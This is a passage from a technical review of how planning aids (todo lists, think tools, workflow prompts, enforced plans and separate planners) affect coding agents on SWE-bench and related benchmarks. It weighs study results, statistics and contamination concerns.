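The baseline was the loop from mini-SWE-agent, without the planner, the memory, the added text or the reproduction checks. Both agents used Qwen3-Coder-30B and attempted all 500 tasks three times. The baseline solved an average of 142.3 tasks (28.5%), and PMCoder solved 167.3 (33.5%). The 95% interval for the gain is 14 to 36 tasks, and PMCoder's worst run solved 20 more tasks than the baseline's best run.

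Zhang and colleagues also tested the planner and the memory separately. The system solved 148.7 tasks with only the planner and 150.7 with only the memory. With both, it solved about ten more than the 157 expected if the two effects added up. In their statistical test, an interaction that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

The obvious explanation for those ten tasks is that a plan becomes more useful when a record of failures can change it, but reproduction scripts and a procedure for recovering from bad edits may account for some of them. The combined system in this comparison has the same scores as the full PMCoder in the main experiment, which included both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the separate contribution of either.

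The scripts seem to help. In the first run of each agent, PMCoder solved 31 more tasks than the baseline, and 19 of those came from the 185 tasks that had a script. Its success rate rose by 10.3 percentage points on those tasks and by 3.8 on the other 315, which had no script. The smaller gain may come from the planner, the memory or the recovery from bad edits.

A case from Django shows how the parts can work together. Output from a Django command stayed in a buffer because a wrapper class didn't pass on the request to flush it. Both agents found the cause. The baseline assumed it couldn't modify Django's core classes and patched a different file. PMCoder corrupted the right file while editing it, but the next tool result included its earlier diagnosis and an instruction to start from a clean copy, and it then made the correct fix. PMCoder solved this task in two runs out of three, and the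 baseline never did.

Much of the overall gain may again come from avoiding wasted runs. The share of tasks that ended with an empty or useless patch fell from 8.3% to 2.7%. That is about 28 fewer tasks per run, slightly more than the number of extra tasks solved. The share that exhausted the context window fell from 6.7% to 3.0%, and the agent repeated failed commands about half as often. In the first run, PMCoder solved only two of the 45 tasks that would take a person more than an hour, and the baseline solved none.

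Single runs with other models gave smaller gains, with 16 more tasks solved for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 14 more for Claude Haiku 4.5. A version built into another harness, OpenHands, solved 23 more tasks with the original Qwen model. The first two gains are close to what chance could produce, but all three tests showed an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues describe PMCoder's overhead as small because it needs one extra model call per task and a few script runs. But its runs were about 10% longer, and the paper doesn't report spending per task, so it's unclear whether PMCoder costs less per solved task than the baseline.

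### Todo lists on newer models

Anthropic has moved away from persistent todo lists in Claude Code. Shihipar writes that as models improved, the repeated reminders made Claude treat the list as binding, even when it should have departed from it. The team replaced the original tool with one called Task, which lets agents share work, record which tasks depend on others, and change or delete tasks.

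According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now provides its task-tracking tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models track multi-step work without a written list, so Anthropic suggests turning the tools on only for applications that log the tasks or show them to a user. Vaughan reported that Codex's plan tool is now opt-in too.

Anthropic publishes no success rates or costs for this change. The change is consistent with the finding that stronger models don't need a list to keep them working, but those models might still finish sooner with one. The savings of around 30% for the two strongest models in Fan and colleagues' study are a reason to check before removing the list.

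An Anthropic engineer reached a similar judgement about "sprints", in which the engineer's harness made an agent running Opus 4.5 build an application one feature at a time. Anthropic removed the sprints with Opus 4.6, which could keep a long build coherent without them, but kept a separate planning agent because the model built less ambitious applications from the original short request alone. The engineer removed one component at a time after an attempt to simplify everything at once had made it hard to tell which parts mattered. However, the evidence is a developer's inspection of individual builds, and the harness also included an agent that tested the result.

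### The think tool

A think tool is a simpler aid. The model calls it with its reasoning, and the call changes nothing in the code. This gives the model room to reconsider after a test fails, but the tool has no list of steps or statuses, so it doesn't track the remaining work.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that adding such a tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score by 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with the tool and 144 without. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point, which makes sense if each sample was a full benchmark run. This many repetitions, far more than most planning studies use, makes chance an unlikely explanation for even this small gain.

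The tool also helped on τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests. On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when Anthropic combined the tool with examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. Without the examples, the tool did about as well as extended thinking, Claude's built-in private reasoning, so much of the improvement came from the examples. The advantage remained when the agent had to succeed on up to five attempts at the same task, which is better evidence of consistency than most coding studies offer.

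Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved. The 1.6% gain was measured on an older model, so it may not carry over to current ones.

A newer test, reported in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), uses visual puzzles instead of a codebase. Removing the think tool from a multi-agent system lowered the share of puzzles it solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%. A single model call with step-by-step reasoning solved only 30%, so most of the system's advantage came from dividing the work among agents and checking answers by running code. The experiment couldn't show how much of the tool's benefit came from the extra reasoning and how much from having a private place to write it. Removing the tool also cut the total cost by 32%,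 and the cost per solved puzzle by about a quarter.

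## Whether agents follow the workflow they are given

Anthropic withdrew Claude Code's todo list partly because Claude followed it too rigidly. Most workflows in coding agents are weaker constraints, consisting of a few lines in the system prompt, and the harness doesn't check whether the agent follows them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 trajectories to find out whether agents follow such instructions and whether following them matters.

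The plan given to agents in the study is a developer's workflow for fixing any bug (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), so the results don't show whether agents follow plans they write themselves.

### Four phases and eight settings

The agent was SWE-agent, whose standard system prompt includes this workflow. For the date bug, navigation means finding and reading `parser.py`. Reproduction means writing a new test that fails because of the bug. The patch is the edit to the parser, and validation means rerunning that test and writing others to check the fix.

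Liu and colleagues changed this part of the prompt in seven ways:

| Setting | Workflow in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | None |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Regression tests added | Run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests |
| Summary added | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, summarise the changes |
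| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

The setting without a plan is direct execution, because the agent still received the issue and an instruction to change the code to satisfy it.

The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. All are much weaker than today's best models. They attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro. The total of 21,120 trajectories works out to 10 runs per task for each model, which is consistent with three runs of the standard plan and one of each variant. Having only one run per variant makes the smaller differences below much less reliable.

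### How the compliance score works

A program labels each action in a trajectory with a phase. Running tests that already existed in the project doesn't belong to any of the four standard phases, so the program treats it as extra activity. Let Φ be the set of planned phases and *S* the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. The score has three parts:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that appear at least once: |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|.
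- **Order compliance** is *L* / |Φ|, where *L* is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order.
- **Phase fidelity** falls when the agent does other kinds of work: |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|.

Overall compliance is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three parts multiplied together.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent started writing reproduction tests at step 1 and only began navigating at step 5. It patched the code at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. In the planned order, the first appearances are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing selection is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. Every phase appears and nothing else does, which gives

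(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

In another example, the agent navigated for three steps, edited the code and submitted it. It skipped reproduction and validation, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5, and the overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. This agent and the previous one both failed their tasks. A third agent went through all four phases in order, then patched and validated again to handle some edge cases. It solved its task, and it scored 1 because returning to an earlier phase does not lower the score.

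The agent in the invented date-repair example at the start of this reference navigated, patched and ran the project's existing tests. It fixed the bug, but those steps would give it a score of (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.58, which is even lower than the score of the agent that skipped half the plan.

The score measures which kinds of work an agent did, not how well it did them. A reproduction test that checks the wrong behaviour counts as much as a good one. Omitting a phase lowers two of the score's three parts. But adding one kind of unplanned work to an otherwise perfect run lowers the overall score only to 0.93, however often the agent does it.

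Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's. But they sampled the first action of each planned phase, so the check is less informative about actions outside the plan.

### With the plan and without it

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order, but it also ran the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini ran them too and usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but it often omitted phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely. Both DeepSeek models often tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code.

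When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models solved fewer of the SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model | Typical run without a plan | Effect on success | Tasks solved only without the plan |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | Some of the standard phases, often without reproduction | Small fall | 34 |
| Devstral-small | All four phases in order, with other work in between | Small fall | 28 |
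| DeepSeek-V3 | Navigate, then patch | Substantial fall | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Navigate, then patch | Largest fall | 11 |

The last column counts only the tasks that a model solved without the plan but not with it. In every row, the model solved a larger number only with the plan, and most of those were of medium difficulty. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 191 tasks (38.4%) with the standard plan. Without the plan, it solved 23 tasks it had previously failed but lost more than 23 others, so its total fell.

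The plan helped least where the model already followed a similar workflow. This is probably due to training, since a model trained repeatedly on a routine may hardly need instructions to follow it. *Devstral* (2025) describes fine-tuning an earlier release of Devstral-small on trajectories from an agent in SWE-Gym, a training environment for coding agents. According to OpenHands' *Devstral*, the developers trained the first release on real GitHub issues and made it compatible with the OpenHands agent, whose prompt contains a similar workflow.

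DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, yet its performance dropped the most without it, which is odd if the plan works by making the agent complete each step. Liu and colleagues suggest that even a plan the model only partly follows can focus its reasoning. Both DeepSeek models also had shorter, simpler trajectories without the plan, which may mean they settled on an answer too soon. Similarly, the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' study of persistent plans gained mostly by not stopping early.

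### How much three runs can settle

Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times to measure chance variation and found a lot. Of the 497 tasks, the number with the same outcome in all three runs was 401 for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. On the remaining 19% to 42% of tasks, the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same prompt.

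This gives a baseline for the number of tasks that agents solved only without the plan. If an agent solves a task in some but not all of three runs, it fails first and succeeds second in a third of the ordered pairs of runs. Rerunning the standard plan would therefore produce about 32 newly solved tasks for GPT-5 mini, 58 for DeepSeek-V3, 63 for Devstral-small and 70 for DeepSeek-R1. Removing the plan produced 34, 23, 28 and 11 respectively, so these totals are no evidence that the plan was blocking solutions.

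To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues then looked only at tasks on which the standard plan had the same outcome in all three runs. Without the plan, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini each solved four tasks that they had failed three times with it, DeepSeek-R1 solved seven, and Devstral-small solved 16. The researchers treat these as deterministic differences, but an agent that fails a task three times may still be able to solve it. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt will fail three times and then succeed on the fourth about 10% of the time, so this would happen on about four of forty such tasks.

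In the setting without validation, after the same filtering, GPT-5 mini solved seven new tasks, Devstral-small 19, DeepSeek-V3 five and DeepSeek-R1 one. For three of the four models, this is slightly more than the number of tasks gained by removing the whole plan. When the researchers read the trajectories from the setting without validation, they found that the agents had validated their patches anyway, and they attributed the gains to remaining randomness.

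The researchers also compared repeated runs of the same setup using McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks solved by only one of two runs are split evenly between them. They found statistically significant differences and took these as confirmation that the agents are nondeterministic. But independent random variation on each task would rarely produce a significant result, so something else may have changed between runs, such as the service hosting a model. The same thing could have changed between the standard plan and a variant, so a significant difference between those two wouldn't necessarily come from the plan.

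The large falls in success are probably real, since they fit the visible changes in the trajectories. The small ones could easily be noise.

### When a reproduction test is wrong

The trajectories are better evidence than the counts that the plan sometimes does harm. In tasks solved only without the plan, Liu and colleagues repeatedly found that the standard plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test. The model then kept patching the code and failing its own test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

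The date bug shows how this could happen. With `dayfirst` on, an agent might write a test expecting `2025-04-03` to mean 4 March, assuming that the day should come before the month even after a year. A correct patch parses it as 3 April and fails the test. An agent that trusts the test will keep changing code that was already right.

The researchers saw the same pattern in the tasks that agents solved only when the plan left out reproduction, so the value of the step depends on how well the model writes tests. Removing it still lowered overall success in both settings, and current models should write better tests than these four did.

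### Why an incomplete plan can be worse than none

Removing the whole plan barely affected GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, but removing only the reproduction phase notably lowered their success, even though three quarters of the instructions remained.

The phase records suggest this happened because the incomplete plan displaced a useful habit, reproducing the bug. Without a plan, the two models fell back on their own routines, which often included this step. They reproduced the bug less often when given a plan that went straight from navigation to patching. A developer who gives an agent the workflow "find the code, fix it, test it" may expect it to fill in missing steps, but the agent may treat the list as complete.

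Even so, the models didn't entirely stop doing reproduction when the plan left it out. Devstral-small's phase fidelity was only about 0.55 in this setting, which implies that a typical run included about two and a half kinds of work beyond the three planned phases, one of which was reproduction.

Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly. It normally uses this phase to catch and refine wrong patches, and without it, the model submitted them too early. Removing validation hurt Devstral-small less than removing reproduction did. It hurt DeepSeek-V3 only a little, as expected, because that model tends to skip validation anyway.

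DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most, but the drops are weak evidence about planning because tool-call errors ended many of its runs. In the setting without reproduction, it produced malformed tool calls on 349 tasks, about 70% of the total. It wrote the calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't execute, and the harness ended the run after repeated errors. The same failures stopped most of its runs without validation and persisted when the researchers added regression tests.

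Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the reproduction step destabilised the model's interaction with the harness. An agent can't follow any workflow if its tool calls don't run. Their explanation may be right, since a small change to a prompt can have unexpected effects. But skipping a test should not affect a model's ability to call tools, and a single run per variant can't rule out a technical fault that coincided with the change.

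Excluding DeepSeek-R1, the evidence that a bad plan is worse than none comes mainly from GPT-5 mini in both reduced settings and Devstral-small in the setting without reproduction. These results are enough to take the risk seriously, but not to say how common it is.

### Added and reordered steps

Running a project's existing tests before and after a fix is good practice, and two of the models did it unprompted. Adding this step to the plan lowered their success slightly, possibly by chance. GPT-5 mini ran the tests at the start as instructed, while Devstral-small ran them only after navigating the code.

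DeepSeek-V3 did worse with the extra tests. On average, its trajectories included fewer than 60% of the six planned phases. The opening test run often produced long output, and the agent turned to setting up the test environment and studying irrelevant results instead of looking for the bug. On the date bug, an agent could spend its first ten steps on a missing package unrelated to dates.

Asking the models to summarize their changes at the end made little difference to how most of them worked. The repair is finished by then, so the instruction has less to disrupt. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra phases do the most harm when they come early in the plan and the model doesn't naturally use them. DeepSeek-V3's results fit that conclusion, but only one added phase came early, and it also produced a lot of text, so the amount of text may matter more than the timing.

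The reordered plan called for patching the code before writing the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this order, and it solved 196 tasks, five more than under the standard order. That gain is well within the variation expected between identical runs. Based on the three standard runs, about 116 tasks would be solved in only one of two identical runs of this model, so the difference between their totals would have a standard error of about √116, or 11 tasks.

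Devstral-small mostly ignored the new order and kept reproducing bugs before patching them. It also solved moderately fewer tasks, as did GPT-5 mini. Perhaps a prompt that contradicts a model's habits distracts it even when it mostly keeps to them.

(The compliance scores for this setting need some caution. Under the published labelling rules, any new test written after a patch counts as validation. Unless the researchers changed the rule for this setting, an agent that followed the reordered plan perfectly would appear to have skipped reproduction.)

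### Reminders every five steps

Repeating the standard plan helped more clearly than any other instruction. When the harness put the plan back into the conversation every five steps, all four models solved more tasks. If reminders had no effect and each model were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would do better about 6% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that the plan loses influence as code, errors and earlier reasoning accumulate after it. *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) reports related evidence that standard agents depend on the plan's text staying in the context and don't maintain the plan in another form. In SWE-agent, though, the plan is already in the system prompt, so a reminder puts a copy close to the model's next decision rather than restoring lost text.

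Liu and colleagues found that reminders kept agents out of unrelated directories and returned them to the repair. But the compliance score rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models solved more tasks without following the plan more closely, at least by that score. The reminders may have helped just by repeating the goal, a possibility that Fan and colleagues' experiment also did not rule out.

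The gains also appeared when the researchers compared only tasks that the standard plan either always solved or never solved. But luck alone could produce a gain in this comparison for a model that fails most tasks, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Such a model has more tasks that the standard plan never solved, where a variant can only gain, than tasks that the plan always solved, where a variant can only lose.

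### Does following the plan cause success?

Across the standard runs, compliance was higher on solved tasks than on unsolved ones, and Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps. Results for individual models are less tidy. The table shows average scores from the runs with reminders, which used the same four phases:

| Model | Phase compliance, solved and unsolved | Order compliance, solved and unsolved | Overall, solved and unsolved |
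|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 and 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.78 and 0.75 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 and 0.28 | 0.59 and 0.28 | 0.71 and 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.92 and 0.91 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has a large gap in compliance between solved and unsolved runs. Its unsolved runs contained an average of about 1.1 of the four phases (28%), so many of them must have ended soon after starting. A run that ends that early will miss most of the plan and fail however good the plan is, so its low compliance is a symptom of the failure.

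GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the tasks it failed. It follows the plan more closely on harder problems and skips reproducing the bug on easier ones, which is sensible because an obvious bug, such as a typo, can be found without a failing test. High compliance is therefore partly a sign of a hard task, so comparing compliance on solved and failed tasks could hide a real benefit from following the plan. Devstral-small follows the plan nearly every time, so there is almost no variation in its compliance to compare with its results.

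Comparing tasks of similar difficulty would help, but the experiments that changed the prompt are better evidence because the researchers decided which plan each agent received. They support the narrower claim that having the standard plan in the prompt raises success for these models, but they don't establish that it does so because the models follow the plan. DeepSeek-R1 benefited most from a plan it mostly didn't follow, and reminders helped three models whose compliance didn't rise.

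### Harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro to see whether the results depended on SWE-bench Verified. These models could solve very few of SWE-bench Pro's 266 Python tasks, so the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

Average compliance across all models and settings fell by 13%. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early and checked their patches with the project's existing tests. The two DeepSeek models often alternated between navigating and patching without reaching validation. Finding the bug is one stage of the four-phase plan, but it can be most of the work on a difficult task.

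The 31 tasks are a poor basis for comparing success between plans. The researchers chose them from tasks that had succeeded with the standard plan, so regression to the mean would make that plan look better than the alternatives even if it weren't.

### Memorised solutions as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suspect that some of these results come from contamination, meaning that the models saw the benchmark's tasks or solutions in training. If a model remembers a fix, it can skip reproduction and still write a correct patch. The standard plan would then interfere by making it write a test it can't get right. The researchers also take Devstral-small's ability to produce correct patches without validating them as a sign of contamination.

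Models remember parts of SWE-bench Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each of the benchmark's issues into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from general to specific, before it could see the code. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall details of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

Models may be guessing some of the answers they appear to recall. For example, a bug report about dates points fairly strongly to a file called `parser.py`. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks, but also up to 53% of the time on files from outside the benchmark.

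None of this shows that memory produced the patches in Liu and colleagues' study. A model can find a simple fix by reading the code, and a bad reproduction test would mislead it just as much as if it had remembered the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the same task in isolated sessions, which could help distinguish recall from reasoning. The method assumes that a memorised solution will come out the same each time, while reasoned solutions will vary. It is harder to apply to short fixes, because there may be only one natural way to write them.

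Contamination could also explain either high or low compliance on SWE-bench Verified. Training on benchmark solutions would lower compliance by letting a model skip steps, while training on successful agent trajectories would raise it by teaching the standard workflow. Only a direct test of what the model remembers about each task could show whether contamination caused the result.

The fall in compliance on SWE-bench Pro can't settle the question, because its tasks are harder as well as less exposed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that moving from an older benchmark to a newer one also changes the tasks, so a difference in scores doesn't isolate memorisation. SWE-bench Pro isn't entirely free of contamination either. *SWE Atlas* notes that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened both benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks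 out of its headline results.

Repeating the study with current models could make the problem worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had no fine-tuning, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that aren't in their input. A fairer test of whether a workflow helps would use issues reported after the model's training ended and run each version of the plan several times.

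## Separate planners and plans enforced by the program

Repeating a workflow every few steps keeps it in the model's recent context, but the model may still not follow it. A harness can instead withhold the plan from the model and use it to choose each request. For the date bug, a plan supplied as text puts all five steps into one input, and the model may go straight to editing `parser.py`. If the program runs the plan, its first request is only to reproduce the fault, and its second, sent after that call ends, is to list the hyphenated formats. The program then sets the order of the requests, though the model may still do something other than what was requested.

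*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares these two designs with direct execution. On SWE-bench Verified, the best program-run plans beat plans handed over as text by 8 to 16 percentage points. It is much less clear how much of that gain comes from enforcing the plan.

### Three conditions and four executors

The study used three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. They attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, along with tasks from three benchmarks outside coding, three times in each condition:

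- With no plan, the model works in an ordinary ReAct loop.
- With the plan as text, the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, and the same ReAct loop receives it as part of its input.
- With an enforced plan, the model chooses a type of plan, and the harness hands the task to an executor, a piece of code written for that type.

The same model plans and does the work in every condition. The researchers also skipped the model's choice and ran all four executors on every task. On the date bug, the executors would work like this:

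- The predefined executor gets a list of steps from the model and sends them back one at a time. The list never changes, even if the model discovers the year-first dates halfway through.
- The sequential executor also sends one step at a time, but after each step another model call reads the result and continues, revises the remaining steps or stops.
- The hierarchical executor has the model split the job into two to four subgoals, such as finding the cause, fixing it and checking other places that parse dates. Further calls split these again, up to three levels deep, until a piece is as small as "search for `dayfirst`". Workers carry out the pieces, and other calls summarise their results.
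- The search executor asks for several competing plans, such as narrowing the hyphen branch or converting hyphens to slashes before parsing. It tries each one on a clean copy of the code. A model acting as judge then picks a result using a checklist written from the task description, without access to the hidden tests.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The table shows the average success rate over the three runs.

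| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |

Providing the plan as text had little effect on success rates, lowering DeepSeek's by 2.4 points, raising Qwen's by 4.4 and leaving Gemma's almost unchanged. The hierarchical executor did best for all three models, so its lead is probably not due only to chance in picking the highest of four scores.

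The paper's abstract highlights DeepSeek's rise from 36% with the plan as text to 44% with the hierarchical executor. But DeepSeek solved 38.4% without a plan, so a developer who switched from direct execution to the hierarchical executor would gain 5.8 points.

The predefined executor gives the fairest comparison between text and control flow, because the model writes one plan and nothing revises it. The match isn't exact, since the text condition also included other types of plan. Running the plan through the program added 1.2 points for DeepSeek, 8.0 for Qwen and 12.1 for Gemma. Weaker models may gain more because the harness keeps prompting them for the next step when they would otherwise have stopped. A persistent plan similarly kept the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' study working.

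The agents also worked under unusual limits. They couldn't run tests or install packages, and they had at most 24 steps. The two strongest models in Fan and colleagues' study typically took more than twice that many on the same benchmark. Without tests, no agent could have seen the year-first case fail after the first edit to the date parser. An ordinary coding agent gets that feedback, which would probably help both direct execution and the sequential executor.

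### What the program actually enforced

The plan is "enforced" only in the sense that the program sends its steps to the model in order. The model may not carry them out, because the predefined executor's prompt describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instructs the model to ignore it if the fix needs something else.

The hierarchical runs completed few of their planned steps. Oota and colleagues report plan completion for one SWE-bench run per model. DeepSeek wrote an average of 13.7 steps per task and completed 2.0, while Qwen wrote 9.4 and completed 2.4. The agents reached the end of the plan on fewer than 1% of tasks. The sequential executor completed every step by the same count but solved fewer tasks than the hierarchical one.

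The hierarchical executor's advantage therefore can't come from carrying out the whole plan. Splitting the job may have helped the models look for the fault in smaller pieces, or the extra calls may have given them more chances to reason about it.

The hierarchical and search executors generally used more tokens and model calls than the other conditions. The researchers argue that computation alone doesn't explain the results, since success didn't rise steadily with either measure. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the search executor solved more tasks than the hierarchical one while using fewer tokens with two of the models.

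On coding tasks, though, a control experiment suggests that computation matters a lot. The researchers ran direct execution three times per task and had the search executor's judge pick one of the results. Success rose from 38.4% to 41.0% for DeepSeek and from 17.9% to 30.4% for Qwen. Without a written plan, this method achieved about 45% of the hierarchical executor's gain for DeepSeek and 83% for Qwen. It also did slightly better than search.

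The control may use more or less computation than the hierarchical executor because it was designed to match search, which tries three or four plans per task. A test at equal spending would be needed to show which costs less per solved task.

### How often agents kept to their own plans

In the plan-as-text condition, a rule-based checker compared each plan with the trajectory. It counted a plan as kept if the agent did all the checkable steps in their original order, with any amount of other work in between. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek kept 25.4% of its plans, Qwen 23.5% and Gemma 12.1%. (The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% across three benchmarks, including this one, but Gemma's 12.1% falls well below it.)

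The agents wrote these plans themselves, whereas the workflow in Liu and colleagues' study came from the developer. The standard is also stricter, because missing one step counts as failing the whole plan. An agent with an independent 80% chance of following each step would follow every step of a three-step plan 51% of the time and of a seven-step plan 21% of the time. The measured rates fell similarly, from 33% to 48% of plans with fewer than four steps, depending on the model, to 4% to 16% of plans with six or seven.

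An agent can have a good reason to break its plan. If it reads `parser.py` and finds a comment listing every hyphenated format, it can reasonably skip the step of searching for them. A model may also revise a sequential plan, but the checker still compares its actions with the original steps. However, the models kept predefined plans, which weren't supposed to change, only slightly more often. DeepSeek kept about 30% of them and Qwen 28%.

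The checker is only modestly reliable. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.35. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The validation didn't include any coding tasks, so the percentages for SWE-bench are best read as rough estimates.

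### Judging plans and choosing between them

If agents often depart from their plans, the quality of a plan may not matter much. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agent did next. The ratings barely predicted success, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18, and even the highest accounts for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes. DeepSeek's plans were rated higher on average in the text condition (2.84) than in the search condition (2.53), but its success rate was lower, at 48% compared with 91%.

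This is weak evidence against the value of good plans, though. Most of the average ratings were close to the maximum, which left little variation to compare with success. Also, a model that sees only the task and the plan can tell whether the plan is sensible, but often can't tell whether it is right. The judge couldn't know where the objects were, so a plan to fetch a mug from the countertop would look fine even if the mug was in a cupboard. In Hadhoud and colleagues' small sample of contest plans, an expert's verdict predicted success far better than these ratings did.

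A harness could also try to match the type of plan to the task, but results on SWE-bench suggest that much of the apparent benefit comes from extra attempts. With DeepSeek, the hierarchical executor solved 44.2% of the tasks, while at least one of the four executors solved 55.2%. Three runs of the hierarchical executor alone came close to that, with at least one run succeeding on 53.8% of the tasks. With Qwen, at least one of three hierarchical runs succeeded on 44.9%, slightly more than the 44.5% solved by at least one of the four executors.

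The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan. When they chose for themselves, DeepSeek solved 41.5% of the tasks, Qwen 31.3% and Gemma 25.7%, all less than when they always used the hierarchical executor. Shuffling DeepSeek's or Qwen's choices among the tasks changed the expected success rate by less than one point, so the choices seem to reflect general preferences rather than the needs of each task. Giving the models examples of tasks matched with suitable plans changed the results on SWE-bench by between −1.1 and +2.7 points. A developer would probably do better to test the four types and use one for every task.

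### Removing the planning agent

Many coding systems give planning to a separate agent with its own prompt. The natural way to test the planner's effect is to remove it and leave everything else unchanged. *AgentForge* (2026) reports this ablation for a system that also has agents for coding, testing and debugging. The full system solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 14.0% for a single agent. Without the planner, its success rate on the first 100 tasks fell almost to the single-agent level.

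But removing the planner also reduced the system to a single coding step, so the experiment did not test the effect of the plan alone. The single-agent baseline was also very weak. In O'Connor's experiments, GPT-5.4 in an ordinary agent loop solved 57% of the same benchmark, far more than AgentForge's whole team. The planner's apparent benefit may not carry over to a model that strong.

*Harness Pro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a planner ablation that is easy to misread because the planner works on the harness, not on coding tasks. The system, HarnessPro, runs a coding agent on ten training tasks. Another agent looks through the trajectories for failures and wasted work. The planner turns these findings into proposed changes to the prompts, tools and limits, and an editor implements them. HarnessPro then uses tests written by a separate agent to select the best versions of the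 harness.

The researchers evaluated the finished harnesses on 100 other tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using GPT-5.5 and Codex. Removing the planner from the version that balances success and cost lowered the success rate from 79% to 73% and raised the average cost per task from $1.26 to $1.42. The cost per solved task rose from $1.59 to $1.95.

With only 100 tasks, the six-point difference has a standard error of about six points if the two scores are independent. It is also the largest difference in six comparisons across two benchmarks. In the other five, removing the planner lowered success by 0 to 2.3 points. Removing it raised the cost in five of the six comparisons, which is better evidence that it is useful to plan changes to a harness. These results don't show whether an agent should plan a bug fix.

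One of HarnessPro's harnesses for Terminal-Bench enforces a limit on how long the agent works, without dictating the steps. It sends the agent a reminder to avoid redundant checks after 14 tool calls and another to focus on finishing and verifying the task after 26, then blocks further calls after 44. When the researchers added similar budget reminders to a harness made with an earlier method, success on SWE-bench Pro fell from 80% to 75%, but the cost per solved task fell from $3.35 to $2.33.

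### A strong planner with a cheaper executor

A separate planner can also be a different model. Plans from larger models helped smaller ones on contest problems, and a plan usually takes far fewer tokens than the work that follows it. A developer might therefore pay for a strong model to plan and use a cheap one for the rest.

On a real codebase, however, the strong model has to read the code before it can write a useful plan. Thangarajah and colleagues let planners such as Claude Opus 4.5 take up to 500 turns before a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model got 100 turns to make the repair. By then the planner may already have found the faulty line. The total cost should therefore include the planner's exploration, and any improvement from its plan may come largely from having a better model look for the bug.

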